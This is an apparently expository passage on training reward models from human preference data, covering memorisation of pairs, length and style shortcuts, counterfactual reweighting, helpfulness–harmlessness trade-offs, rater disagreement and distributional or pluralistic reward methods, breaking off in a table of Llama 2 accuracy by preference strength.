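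For each dataset the researchers trained 25 reward models. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other 5. They kept all of a user's pairs together so a model couldn't learn about a held-out pair from the same user's other choices. They started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, and trained for three epochs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones (here 2% of the total).

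Most pairs had high seen and unseen probabilities, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what distinguished them, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, refusals and flattery, and added the datasets' information about users and source models. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's probabilities and memorisation score from the differences between its two responses. The network explained 33% to 39% of the variation in memorisation. The table shows the average contribution of the main feature groups to these predictions. Only the relative sizes matter.

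| Dataset and group of features | Seen probability | Unseen probability | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM: compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community: estimated strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
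| Community: traits of the user | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

### What the models memorised

Training pairs with a strong preference gained the most from being seen. In PRISM, the seen probability rose steadily with the gap between a user's two ratings, while the unseen probability hardly changed except at the largest gaps. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. In their view, a good reward model would handle obvious pairs with general rules and memorise only difficult or controversial ones. Instead, the models widened margins that were already safe, which lowers the training loss but does little to improve predictions on new pairs.

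The reward models also memorised features of how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, the most important group of features was the identity of the model that wrote each response. The reward models never received this information but could apparently infer it from style, and they favoured much the same source models as the users did. When a user went against this pattern and rejected a response from a popular model, the unseen probability dropped sharply, but the seen probability dropped much less because the reward models had memorised the exception.

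In Community, where one model wrote everything, the corresponding group was users with at most a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on these users' pairs if they hadn't trained on them. The dataset's creators had recruited nearly all of these users in a second wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their topics or their command of English. They conclude that the models had memorised a by-product of recruitment. But these users may want different things from an answer. About 79% of all users had a degree or had done graduate study, so a model trained mostly on their choices might predict the others' choices poorly.

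Length behaved like a shortcut with memorised exceptions. In PRISM, length and complexity affected the probabilities for unseen pairs more than twice as much as those for seen pairs. The models usually got a pair right without having seen it if the chosen response was longer or more complex, but tended to need the pair in their training data if the chosen response was shorter. A separate analysis that searched for features automatically supports this, since the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs were typically ones in which the user had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. Community gives much weaker support, since its length measures have no consistent relation to memorisation. All its responses come from one model, so a reward model has less difference in style to exploit.

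The pattern was similar for compliance. The models readily generalised to pairs in which the user chose a response that did what the prompt asked, but they had to memorise many pairs in which the user preferred a response with a disclaimer or a comment about being an AI. The evidence on outright refusals is weaker, because they distinguished the two responses in fewer than 2% of PRISM pairs and lowered the seen and unseen probabilities by similar amounts.

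### The user-margin objection and other limits

An awkward feature of the result on strong preferences is that, for PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues included the strength of the user's preference in the training loss. They sorted the rating gaps into four equal groups with values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and added a term for this value to the predicted margin inside the logistic function. The scheme comes from Meta's Llama 2, where the value is subtracted, giving a loss of −log σ(m − value). A pair in the strongest group then needs a predicted margin one unit larger than a pair in the weakest group to reach the same loss. At a predicted margin of zero, its error is 0.73 instead of 0.50, so its gradient is almost 50% larger.

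If the PRISM models used this version, their training built in some of the link between strong preferences and high seen probabilities. Verhoeven and colleagues quote the Llama 2 developers' remark that the term helps on clearly separable pairs and hurts on similar ones. The formula in their appendix probably contains misprints, because it subtracts the chosen response's score from itself. It also has a plus sign, which, if correct, would weaken the pull of strongly preferred pairs and make the result more surprising.

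Community partly answers the objection. Its users gave no ratings, so the loss had no rating-based term, yet strength of preference was again the best predictor of seen probability. But strength here is estimated from prompts that several users answered. When those users disagreed, the data contained opposite labels for the same two responses. A model given only the text can't fit both, so its seen probability for such pairs has to be low. When the users agreed, several copies of the same label pushed the model in the same direction. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would therefore produce much of this pattern without any misplaced memorisation.

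An ideal reward model probably would not memorise close pairs. The single label on such a pair is little better than a coin toss, so a model gains almost nothing by memorising it. The case for memorising is stronger for conflict pairs and real exceptions to a rule, where the label carries information that the model's general rules miss. A strong preference is also not always a clear one. A user who rates two responses 95 and 10 may have unusual tastes that no model could predict from other people's choices.

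Another limit is that only five models were trained without any given pair, which is few for estimating an average. If their probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average has a standard error of about 0.07, larger than many memorisation scores. The feature analysis finds associations, so it can't show what caused a pair to be memorised. All the models were deliberately trained for three epochs, although one gave the best validation results. This makes memorisation easier to study but probably exaggerates how much a normally trained reward model memorises. Using LoRA has the opposite effect, since earlier studies found that it leads to less memorisation than training all the weights.

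Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and ten training runs. Pairs' memorisation scores correlated strongly with those from the 1-billion-parameter model, and the same groups of features mattered in nearly the same order. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The findings are therefore unlikely to be specific to the smaller model, but the researchers don't claim that they hold for models above 10 billion parameters.

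### Training curves and the number of epochs

Memorisation is visible in the training loss. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so the training loss measures performance on unseen pairs and stays close to the validation loss. When the second epoch begins, the pairs repeat and the training loss drops abruptly. Verhoeven and colleagues saw such a drop at every epoch boundary, along with a sharp rise in gradient size, and five runs that they extended to ten epochs continued in the same way. If the validation loss doesn't drop too, the size of the drop in training loss shows how much better the model does on pairs it has seen before.

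Wang and colleagues found the same separation on HH-RLHF. Training and validation accuracy rose almost together in the first epoch. After that, training accuracy kept improving while validation accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. They also observed what they call reward inflation, in which scores rose noticeably and training loss fell at the end of an epoch, but the average difference in score between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed.

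The loss depends only on the difference between a pair's two scores (the margin), but the average loss can fall while the average margin stays the same. Two pairs with margins of 4 and −2 have an average margin of 1 and an average loss of 1.07. If both margins become 1, the average margin is unchanged but the average loss falls to 0.31. Memorising exceptions could produce such a change, because it raises the most negative margins. The rise in the scores themselves does not affect the loss. Verhoeven and colleagues added a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero.

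Validation accuracy alone doesn't reveal a shortcut. Suppose 70% of the validation pairs follow the length rule, and a model ranks 95% of these correctly but only 15% of the exceptions. Its overall accuracy is 71%, which looks respectable for preference data. The same predictions can be used to report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, which would expose the problem.

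Most of the evidence favours stopping after about one epoch, although the harm from continuing varies widely. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, says the reward model's performance collapsed catastrophically on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trained for one epoch, followed by a second stage on about 350,000 high-quality pairs. Many of these had graded labels, such as 0.999 when the preference was certain and 0.5 when a tie was verified. Verhoeven and colleagues found a mild decline between one epoch and three, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community.

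Repetition did little harm to other models. Singhal and colleagues normally trained for one or two epochs, but when they continued to five, accuracy on new pairs didn't fall significantly. Most of the training margins in those runs were still near zero, so the models had apparently memorised little, which would explain the small effect. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports only minor variation in validation loss among reward models with 44 million parameters that trained for five epochs. The data had no added label noise, and small models have less capacity to memorise. The differences in validation loss also didn't predict which reward models would work well when used to select responses or train a language model. The one with the highest loss did well, while some with lower losses failed.

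Early stopping limits memorisation but leaves the shortcut in place. Brief training gives accidental labels little influence, as the one-step result of Zhu and colleagues implies, but it gives the most weight to the feature with the largest average difference. In the two-feature example, a developer who stops at step 11 gets a model that has memorised no pairs but scores responses almost entirely by length.

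### Reweighting pairs that depend on style

If a reward model prefers a response because it is accurate, removing its headings and filler phrases should change the margin very little. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea during training to find pairs that teach shortcuts. For each pair, it uses fixed rules to create several counterfactual versions of the chosen response, which keep the content but remove formatting, repetition or a confident tone. In mathematics and code, all the numbers must stay the same. The rejected response is not changed.

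At each training step, the current model scores the original and the rewritten versions. If the original margin is m and the rewritten versions give margins m₁ to m_K, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of the m_k below zero),
weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where μ sets an extra penalty for versions that the model ranks below the rejected response. The pair's ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is multiplied by the weight. Take a pair with a margin of 1.2 whose two rewritten versions have margins of 1.1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.2, so the weight is 0.8. If the rewritten margins are 0.4 and −0.2, the average change is 1.1 and the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

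Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, starting from Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on two versions of RewardBench and on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in each hard comparison has the more attractive style.

| | 4B, standard loss | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, standard loss | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
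| RM-Bench, easy comparisons | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The gains came mostly on hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer and a method against shortcuts should help. The smaller model's accuracy on these rose from 41.3%, worse than guessing, to 50.0%, which removes much of its bias towards style but doesn't make it a good judge of them. Accuracy barely changed on easy comparisons, where style favours the correct answer. By subject, the smaller model's RM-Bench scores rose by 8.2 points on safety and 5.7 on chat, but only by 1.9 on mathematics and 0.8 on code, because reducing the influence of style helps little when the model can't tell which answer is correct.

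The timing of the measurements made a large difference. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed all the weights before training, the smaller model scored 66.4% overall on RM-Bench, below the 69.0% it scored with the standard loss. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and recomputing them after every further 5% of training gave 72.6%. An untrained reward model does not yet rely on any shortcut, so its sensitivity to style doesn't predict which pairs will cause trouble later. Measuring throughout training slowed it by about 12%.

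Using the rewritten responses as extra training pairs worked less well than using them only for measurement. With a moderate weight on these pairs, the smaller model's average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 73.8%, still above the 71.9% from standard training. This may be because the rewriting rules sometimes remove useful content, so the extra labels teach the model to ignore it.

The weighting formula has two weaknesses. First, it uses the absolute change in the margin, so a pair whose margin falls from 10 to 9 gets the minimum weight even though the model's preference has hardly changed. Second, it penalises negative margins even when the original margin was already negative. A short, correct answer that the model already ranks below a long, wrong one will usually stay below it after rewriting, so the penalty lowers the weight of an exception that could teach the model not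 to rely on length.

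## Trade-offs between criteria and disagreement among raters

A reward model should ideally ignore shortcuts such as length, but it should count both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it has to learn how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. The most informative comparisons for learning this are those where one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless, but they are a minority, and raters often disagree about them.

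### What a conflict pair reveals about the weights

Suppose that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its helpfulness H and its harmlessness S,

r = w_H × H + w_S × S,

with positive weights. If ΔH and ΔS are the differences between the chosen and the rejected response, the model ranks the pair correctly when

w_H × ΔH + w_S × ΔS > 0.

If the chosen response is better on both criteria, any positive weights will rank it higher. For example, if it scores one point higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, a reward model ranks the pair correctly whether it weights helpfulness a hundred times as much as harmlessness or the reverse.

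Now suppose a rater chooses a response that is one unit more helpful but one unit less harmless than the alternative, so the differences are (+1, −1). The weights must then satisfy w_H > w_S. In another pair the rater chooses a response with differences of (−1, +2), which requires 2w_S > w_H. Together the two choices imply

1 < w_H / w_S < 2.

Helpfulness counts for more than harmlessness, but less than twice as much. Another pair narrows this range only if the ratio it tests lies between one and two. A choice between one unit of helpfulness and 1.5 units of harmlessness would cut the range in half, while a choice between one unit and ten would not narrow it at all. Nearly everyone chooses the refusal when the request is for a singer's home address, so that conflict pair rules out only an extreme preference for literal helpfulness.

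Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned how to weigh the criteria against each other. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 10% of pairs, and the raters favour helpfulness in half of those. A model that ignores harmlessness ranks the other 90% correctly and gets half of the conflicts right, so its accuracy is 95% even though it does no better than chance on the conflicts. Real labels limit even a perfect model's accuracy, so the missing five points would be hard to notice.

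How often raters choose a response gives more information than which response they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal w_H × ΔH + w_S × ΔS. If raters choose a response that is one unit more helpful and equally harmless 82% of the time, w_H is about 1.5. If they choose one that is one unit more harmless and equally helpful 73% of the time, w_S is about 1. The ratio of w_H to w_S is then about 1.5, even though neither comparison required raters to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. But this inference depends heavily on the logistic formula. Raters may choose more consistently on helpfulness because it is easier to see, not because they care about it more.

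A reward model also learns slowly from pairs in which the criteria conflict. Suppose that in 90% of a dataset's pairs, one response is one unit better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the other 10%, one response is one unit more helpful and the other is one unit more harmless, and 70% of raters prefer the more helpful one. The margin is w_H + w_S on the agreeing pairs and w_H − w_S on the conflict pairs. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient step raises w_H by an average of 0.47 and w_S by 0.43, times the learning rate. The margin on agreeing pairs therefore grows by 0.90 and the margin on conflict pairs by only 0.04, a more than 22-fold difference. The gap is this large because conflict pairs are nine times rarer and the 30% of votes for harmlessness offset part of the 70% for helpfulness, leaving a net 40%.

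With a learning rate of 0.1, the agreeing pairs pass a margin of 0.42 on the sixth step. The conflict pairs take about 150 steps to reach the same margin, which is only half their correct one. A developer who stops training early gets nearly equal weights on the criteria, whatever the raters wanted.

### How often criteria conflict in real data

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) counted conflicts between principles in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of safety comparisons. It used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from a project that had gathered them from users. For each principle separately, GPT-4o judged which response in a pair followed it better, or whether neither did. A pair counts as a conflict if at least two principles favour different responses, as a consensus if at least one principle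 favours one response and none favours the other, and as indifferent if no principle favours either.

Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of the pairs. A reward model that ranked these pairs at random would therefore be only about 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate than one that ranked them all as the raters did.

When the 21 principles, as GPT-4o applied them, agreed on the better response, the human labels still went against them on 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because a rater may have cared about something the principles leave out, or GPT-4o may have applied a principle wrongly. Whatever the cause, the labels on pairs that should be clear are noisy enough to obscure what a reward model could learn from pairs on which the principles conflict.

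To estimate the raters' priorities, Buyl and colleagues treated each conflict between two principles as a match, which a principle wins if the rater chose the response it favours. They then fitted a weight for each principle with the logistic formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to responses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked highest, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked lowest. No principle won all its matches. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) takes such results as a sign that annotators have to interpret principles case by case, since "avoid harm" doesn't specify what to do when it conflicts with another principle. But fixed weights could produce the same results. In the example with a ratio between one and two, helpfulness wins one match and loses the other only because the stakes differ, and the match results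 don't include how much the responses differed.

Reward models learned these average priorities fairly well. Buyl and colleagues compared rankings by the share of principle pairs that two annotators ordered differently, which would be about 50% for a random ranking. Two reward models they trained on HH-RLHF differed from the human raters on 14% and 21% of pairs, and two trained on PKU-SafeRLHF both differed on 16%, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points. A reward model can therefore learn which principle usually prevails, but comparing rankings can't show whether it has learned the right exchange rate between principles.

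The priorities did not carry over to the language models trained with these reward models. On HH-RLHF, a Llama model differed from the raters on 69% of principle pairs before this training and 71% after it, and a Mistral model differed on 39% before and 44% after. The measurement may account for part of this result, because the researchers asked each language model which of two responses was better, whereas the training had changed how it writes responses.

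### One score for raters who want different things

The right weighting of criteria may depend on the prompt. Caution probably matters more in a question about drug doses than in a request for a crime story. A reward model can learn this because the prompt is part of its input, but it needs training pairs in which the criteria conflict for both kinds of prompt. It can't adjust for information missing from its input, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context.

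Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and prefer an answer without the grant by 1 unit, while the other 20% prefer an answer with it by 10 units. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But only 20% of the votes favour it, so the fitted reward gap is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

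A reward model that gives each response a single score can rank one response above another that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare all responses equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. For example, if 60% of raters rank A above B and B above C, while the other 40% rank B above C and C above A, then B has a Borda count of 0.7 and A has 0.6. The model therefore scores B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A.

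| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Response B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Response C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted model scores B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. More training would not correct this, but someone who looked only at the A–B pair might think the model was just slow to learn it. The theorem assumes that every response has its own freely adjustable score, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite, so it describes a neural network with shared weights only roughly.

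If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, the fitted order still matches the order of average values under mild conditions. But in general, no method that uses only choices is guaranteed to recover the averages, even from unlimited data, because choices show how many people prefer a response but not how strongly they prefer it.

Real votes partly support this. In their study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its predicted ratings for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The average difference was 1.22 when raters disagreed, and it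 rose to 1.34 when their opposing preferences were strong.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat divided pairs much like agreed ones. In their figures, though, divided pairs fall about halfway between ties and agreed pairs, which is a milder failure. Sharper disagreement also made the model more decisive, which is more troubling. Training on every individual vote did not clearly solve the problem. On MultiPref, it made a Bradley–Terry model less confident overall, lowering its average confidence in its preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

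Verbosity was the most common source of disagreement. Among the pairs the researchers classified, it played a part in 38% of those that divided raters in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. A reward model's length bias may therefore be partly a real majority preference applied to everybody.

### Pairs that stay misranked after training

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs that a reward model still ranks wrongly after training on them. They used two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The earlier model was trained on data about summaries, web answers and instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF. For each of the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, they checked whether the two models agreed with the human choice. They also had GPT-4 Turbo mark which responses were helpful and which were harmless, and derived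 GPT-4 Turbo's choice from these marks.

| Ranking by the earlier and the later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 18% | 34% |

Training on HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 57% to 74%, although 8% of all pairs went from being ranked correctly to being ranked incorrectly.

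The reward model had learned general values but applied them even to pairs whose labels went against them. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features, and Revel and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 in the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 in the later one, whose scores run from about −8.5 to 6.2. The effect of eloquence shrank from 1.40 to 0.81. Misranking was more likely when the rejected response had desirable features or the chosen one had undesirable features.

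Many of those labels may be wrong, since GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with them. But the agreement rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they exclude the 73% of all pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Its choices on conflict pairs also depended on a fixed rule, which the paper states inconsistently. The rule gives priority to helpfulness, yet it prefers a response that is less helpful and less harmful. A rater who weighed the two criteria differently would look mistaken. The 34% therefore includes both wrong labels and legitimate trade-offs, which the analysis does not separate.

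Revel and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that a correctly ranked pair became misranked rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive in tone, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, but a slight change of tone can decide the ranking when a pair's scores are nearly equal.

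### Training on helpfulness and harmlessness in turn

Developers often collect data for one criterion at a time and train on each new set as it arrives. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues tested what this does to the criterion learned first in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs in both orders, using up to 9,000 pairs per stage in HH-RLHF. After each stage they measured accuracy and the average predicted margin on held-out pairs of both kinds. The original model served as the reference throughout, so its accuracy is 50% and its margin is zero by definition.

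| Dataset and order | Test pairs | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless first | Harmless | 67.0% | 61.4% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| | Helpful | 38.1% | 57.8% | −0.51 | 0.28 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful first | Helpful | 66.1% | 55.4% | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| | Harmless | 41.1% | 59.7% | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless first | Harmless | 95.6% | 95.9% | 14.07 | 16.93 |
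| | Helpful | 51.4% | 58.7% | 0.76 | 1.58 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful first | Helpful | 67.3% | 57.4% | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| | Harmless | 73.5% | 95.4% | 1.32 | 13.18 |

In HH-RLHF, training on either criterion alone made the model worse at the other, and the second stage of training undid part of the gain from the first. Harmlessness ended slightly ahead whichever criterion came first. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where harmlessness gives a much stronger signal, later training on helpfulness did not reduce performance on harmlessness.

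The order of training and the strength of each signal determined these balances, rather than any rater's choice. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in the two HH-RLHF sets overlap, and no pair appears with opposite labels, so the model had almost no examples of someone weighing helpfulness against harmlessness in the same case. The main results include no run on the two sets mixed together, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from training in sequence.

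For individual pairs, Bhandari and colleagues used a different margin, the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and the rejected response. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, this margin rose on only 39.3% of 1,000 helpfulness pairs. The largest losses were among the quarter of pairs with the highest margins after the first stage. When helpfulness training followed harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin rose on 71.8% of the harmlessness pairs, by an average of 0.03 in the lowest quarter and 0.15 in the highest. The clearest pairs, those with the highest margins, changed most in both cases, but in opposite directions. Some of their losses on HH-RLHF may be due to chance, because a quirk of the first stage can put a pair in the highest quarter and later training can remove it.

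The average margin can also rise while the reward model ranks fewer pairs correctly. In the last PKU-SafeRLHF run, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by ten points, so large increases on some pairs outweighed decreases on many others.

Criteria don't always conflict. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction-following alone brought accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, and a second stage of training on honesty improved accuracy on both. Responses in that dataset that are better on one criterion tend to be better on the other, so the pairs are easy to learn but nearly useless for learning how much weight to give each criterion when they conflict.

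To find out why the first criterion suffered, Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the two criteria's gradients during the second stage. The average cosine was −0.004 and −0.007 in the two HH-RLHF runs, almost a right angle, and they see little evidence that the criteria conflict directly. But the measurement doesn't rule out a direct conflict. They trained about 84 million weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, dozens of times smaller than the measured values. Random variation between batches also pushes a measured cosine towards zero. And the first stage clearly moved the weights in a direction that hurt the other criterion, since accuracy on it fell to about 40%.

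### Separate scores and distributions of scores

An obvious remedy is to train a separate reward model for each criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both halves together. They tested each model on held-out helpfulness pairs and on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak prompt, the model scored a safe response and a harmful one.

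| Training data and method | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Each specialised model was better at its own criterion than the combined one, and the model trained only on harmlessness was useless for judging helpfulness. Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness would keep both abilities, but developers would still have to choose the weights w_H and w_S to combine them. They would make that choice openly and could change the weights without retraining. Separate scores require data that record which criterion each rater applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this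 option but did not test such a combined score.

Their own method doesn't need that record. It gives each response a range of possible scores, which should be wide when the hidden context matters. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that 63% of raters prefer the harmful answer. A cautious developer can compare the lowest 1% of each distribution instead, which starts at about −5.0 for the harmful answer and −0.2 for the refusal, so the refusal wins.

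The last two rows of the table come from a second version, which uses a set of fixed score levels instead of the normal curve. Judging responses by the low end of their score distributions reduced the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing helpfulness accuracy, which was two points below the standard model's. The method also detected that the combined data mix two criteria. With the normal version, the text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on helpfulness pairs and 77% on harmlessness pairs, but only 53% on the combined set. Zhang and colleagues report that distributions also help distinguish pairs on which raters disagree from pairs on which they agree. The probability of ranking a random pair of the first kind as more divisive than a random pair of the second was 0.16 higher than with standard reward models.

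Judging an answer by the low end means judging it by the worst plausible opinion of it. This is sensible for jailbreaks, but for necklace advice it would penalise any answer that a minority finds too long or too short.

### Sets of reward functions that match the split

Another approach keeps raters' differing opinions separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer a response equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first and third functions prefer response A, then 70% of raters should prefer A.

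A weighted set of reward functions can treat conflict pairs and agreeing pairs differently. Suppose functions with a total weight of 0.55 value helpfulness more, and the rest value harmlessness more. All of them rank a (+1, +1) pair the same way, but they split 55 to 45 on a (+1, −1) pair, which is correct if the raters split in the same proportion.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward functions is enough, because the number needed to bring the average squared error down to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares, so in practice they add functions one at a time and train each on the error left by the earlier ones. The functions need not correspond to real groups of people, since infinitely many mixtures of opinion can produce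 the same vote shares and the true mixture can't be identified from anonymous votes.

In experiments on four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that only names a winner could. That benchmark is easy to beat when the vote is close. If 55% of raters prefer A, naming A as the winner gives a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20, while two equally weighted functions that disagree predict 50%, which gives an error of 0.0025. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts a probability, and it could predict 55% exactly. The comparison therefore shows that a set can represent a split among raters, but doesn't establish that it does so more accurately than one well-calibrated model.

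The stronger argument for a set of reward functions is that developers can train one language model on each, then show users a range of answers or let them pick the model they like. A language model trained on a single score will favour the higher-scoring response, even if only 55% of people prefer it. Halpern and colleagues found that their functions ranked the same 100 responses quite differently. It is less clear that these differences reflect human opinions, because imperfect models also disagree through error, and one of the four datasets contains scores from other models instead of human votes.

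### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use decision times to recover information that single votes leave out. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, +b for response A or −b for response B. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the value of A minus the value of B to that person. The probability p of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average decision time is b(2p − 1)/v.

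With a threshold of 1, this gives the following values for three groups of raters.

| Raters | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| All slightly prefer A (v = 0.1) | 55% | 1.00 |
| All strongly prefer A (v = 1.47) | 95% | 0.61 |
| Half strongly prefer A, half strongly prefer B | 50% | 0.61 |

The first and last groups look almost the same from their votes alone, but their decision times differ by nearly 40%, which distinguishes a near-tie from a firm division. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from its response time. The average of the weighted choices approaches the average difference in value, even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. For the Pell Grant, this would let the low-income students' stronger preference count. The method estimates the threshold b from the same response times, so b need not be known in advance.

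In simulations that followed the drift-diffusion model, the error of an estimate based only on choices leveled off as the data grew, while the error of the new method kept shrinking. The only test on real people used 13,793 decisions in which 98 participants chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. The aim was to recover the participants' average weights for money and delay. With 5,000 decisions, the new estimate was less than 4 degrees from the target direction, compared with about 6.5 degrees for the estimate based only on choices. Both were close to the target, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had also computed the target from each participant's choices.

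Nobody has yet shown that this works for responses from language models, and standard preference datasets don't record response times. Comparing two sums of money takes only a glance, but a rater comparing the long and the short answer about necklaces spends most of the time reading. Someone who stops to check a fact may be slow and still have a strong preference. The basic method also assumes that all raters share the same threshold, but some are more careful. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for different thresholds and for time spent taking in the options, but a rater's reading time varies from pair to pair.

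## How well reward models judge subtle pairs

Reward models usually agree with raters who strongly prefer one response, but they do little better than guessing when raters see almost no difference. Weak preferences differ from subtle errors, and reward models fail on the two for different reasons.

### Accuracy by preference strength

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) breaks down reward model accuracy by how strongly raters preferred one response over another, which they rated on a four-step scale. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested them on 1,000 held-out comparisons from each batch of data.

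| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
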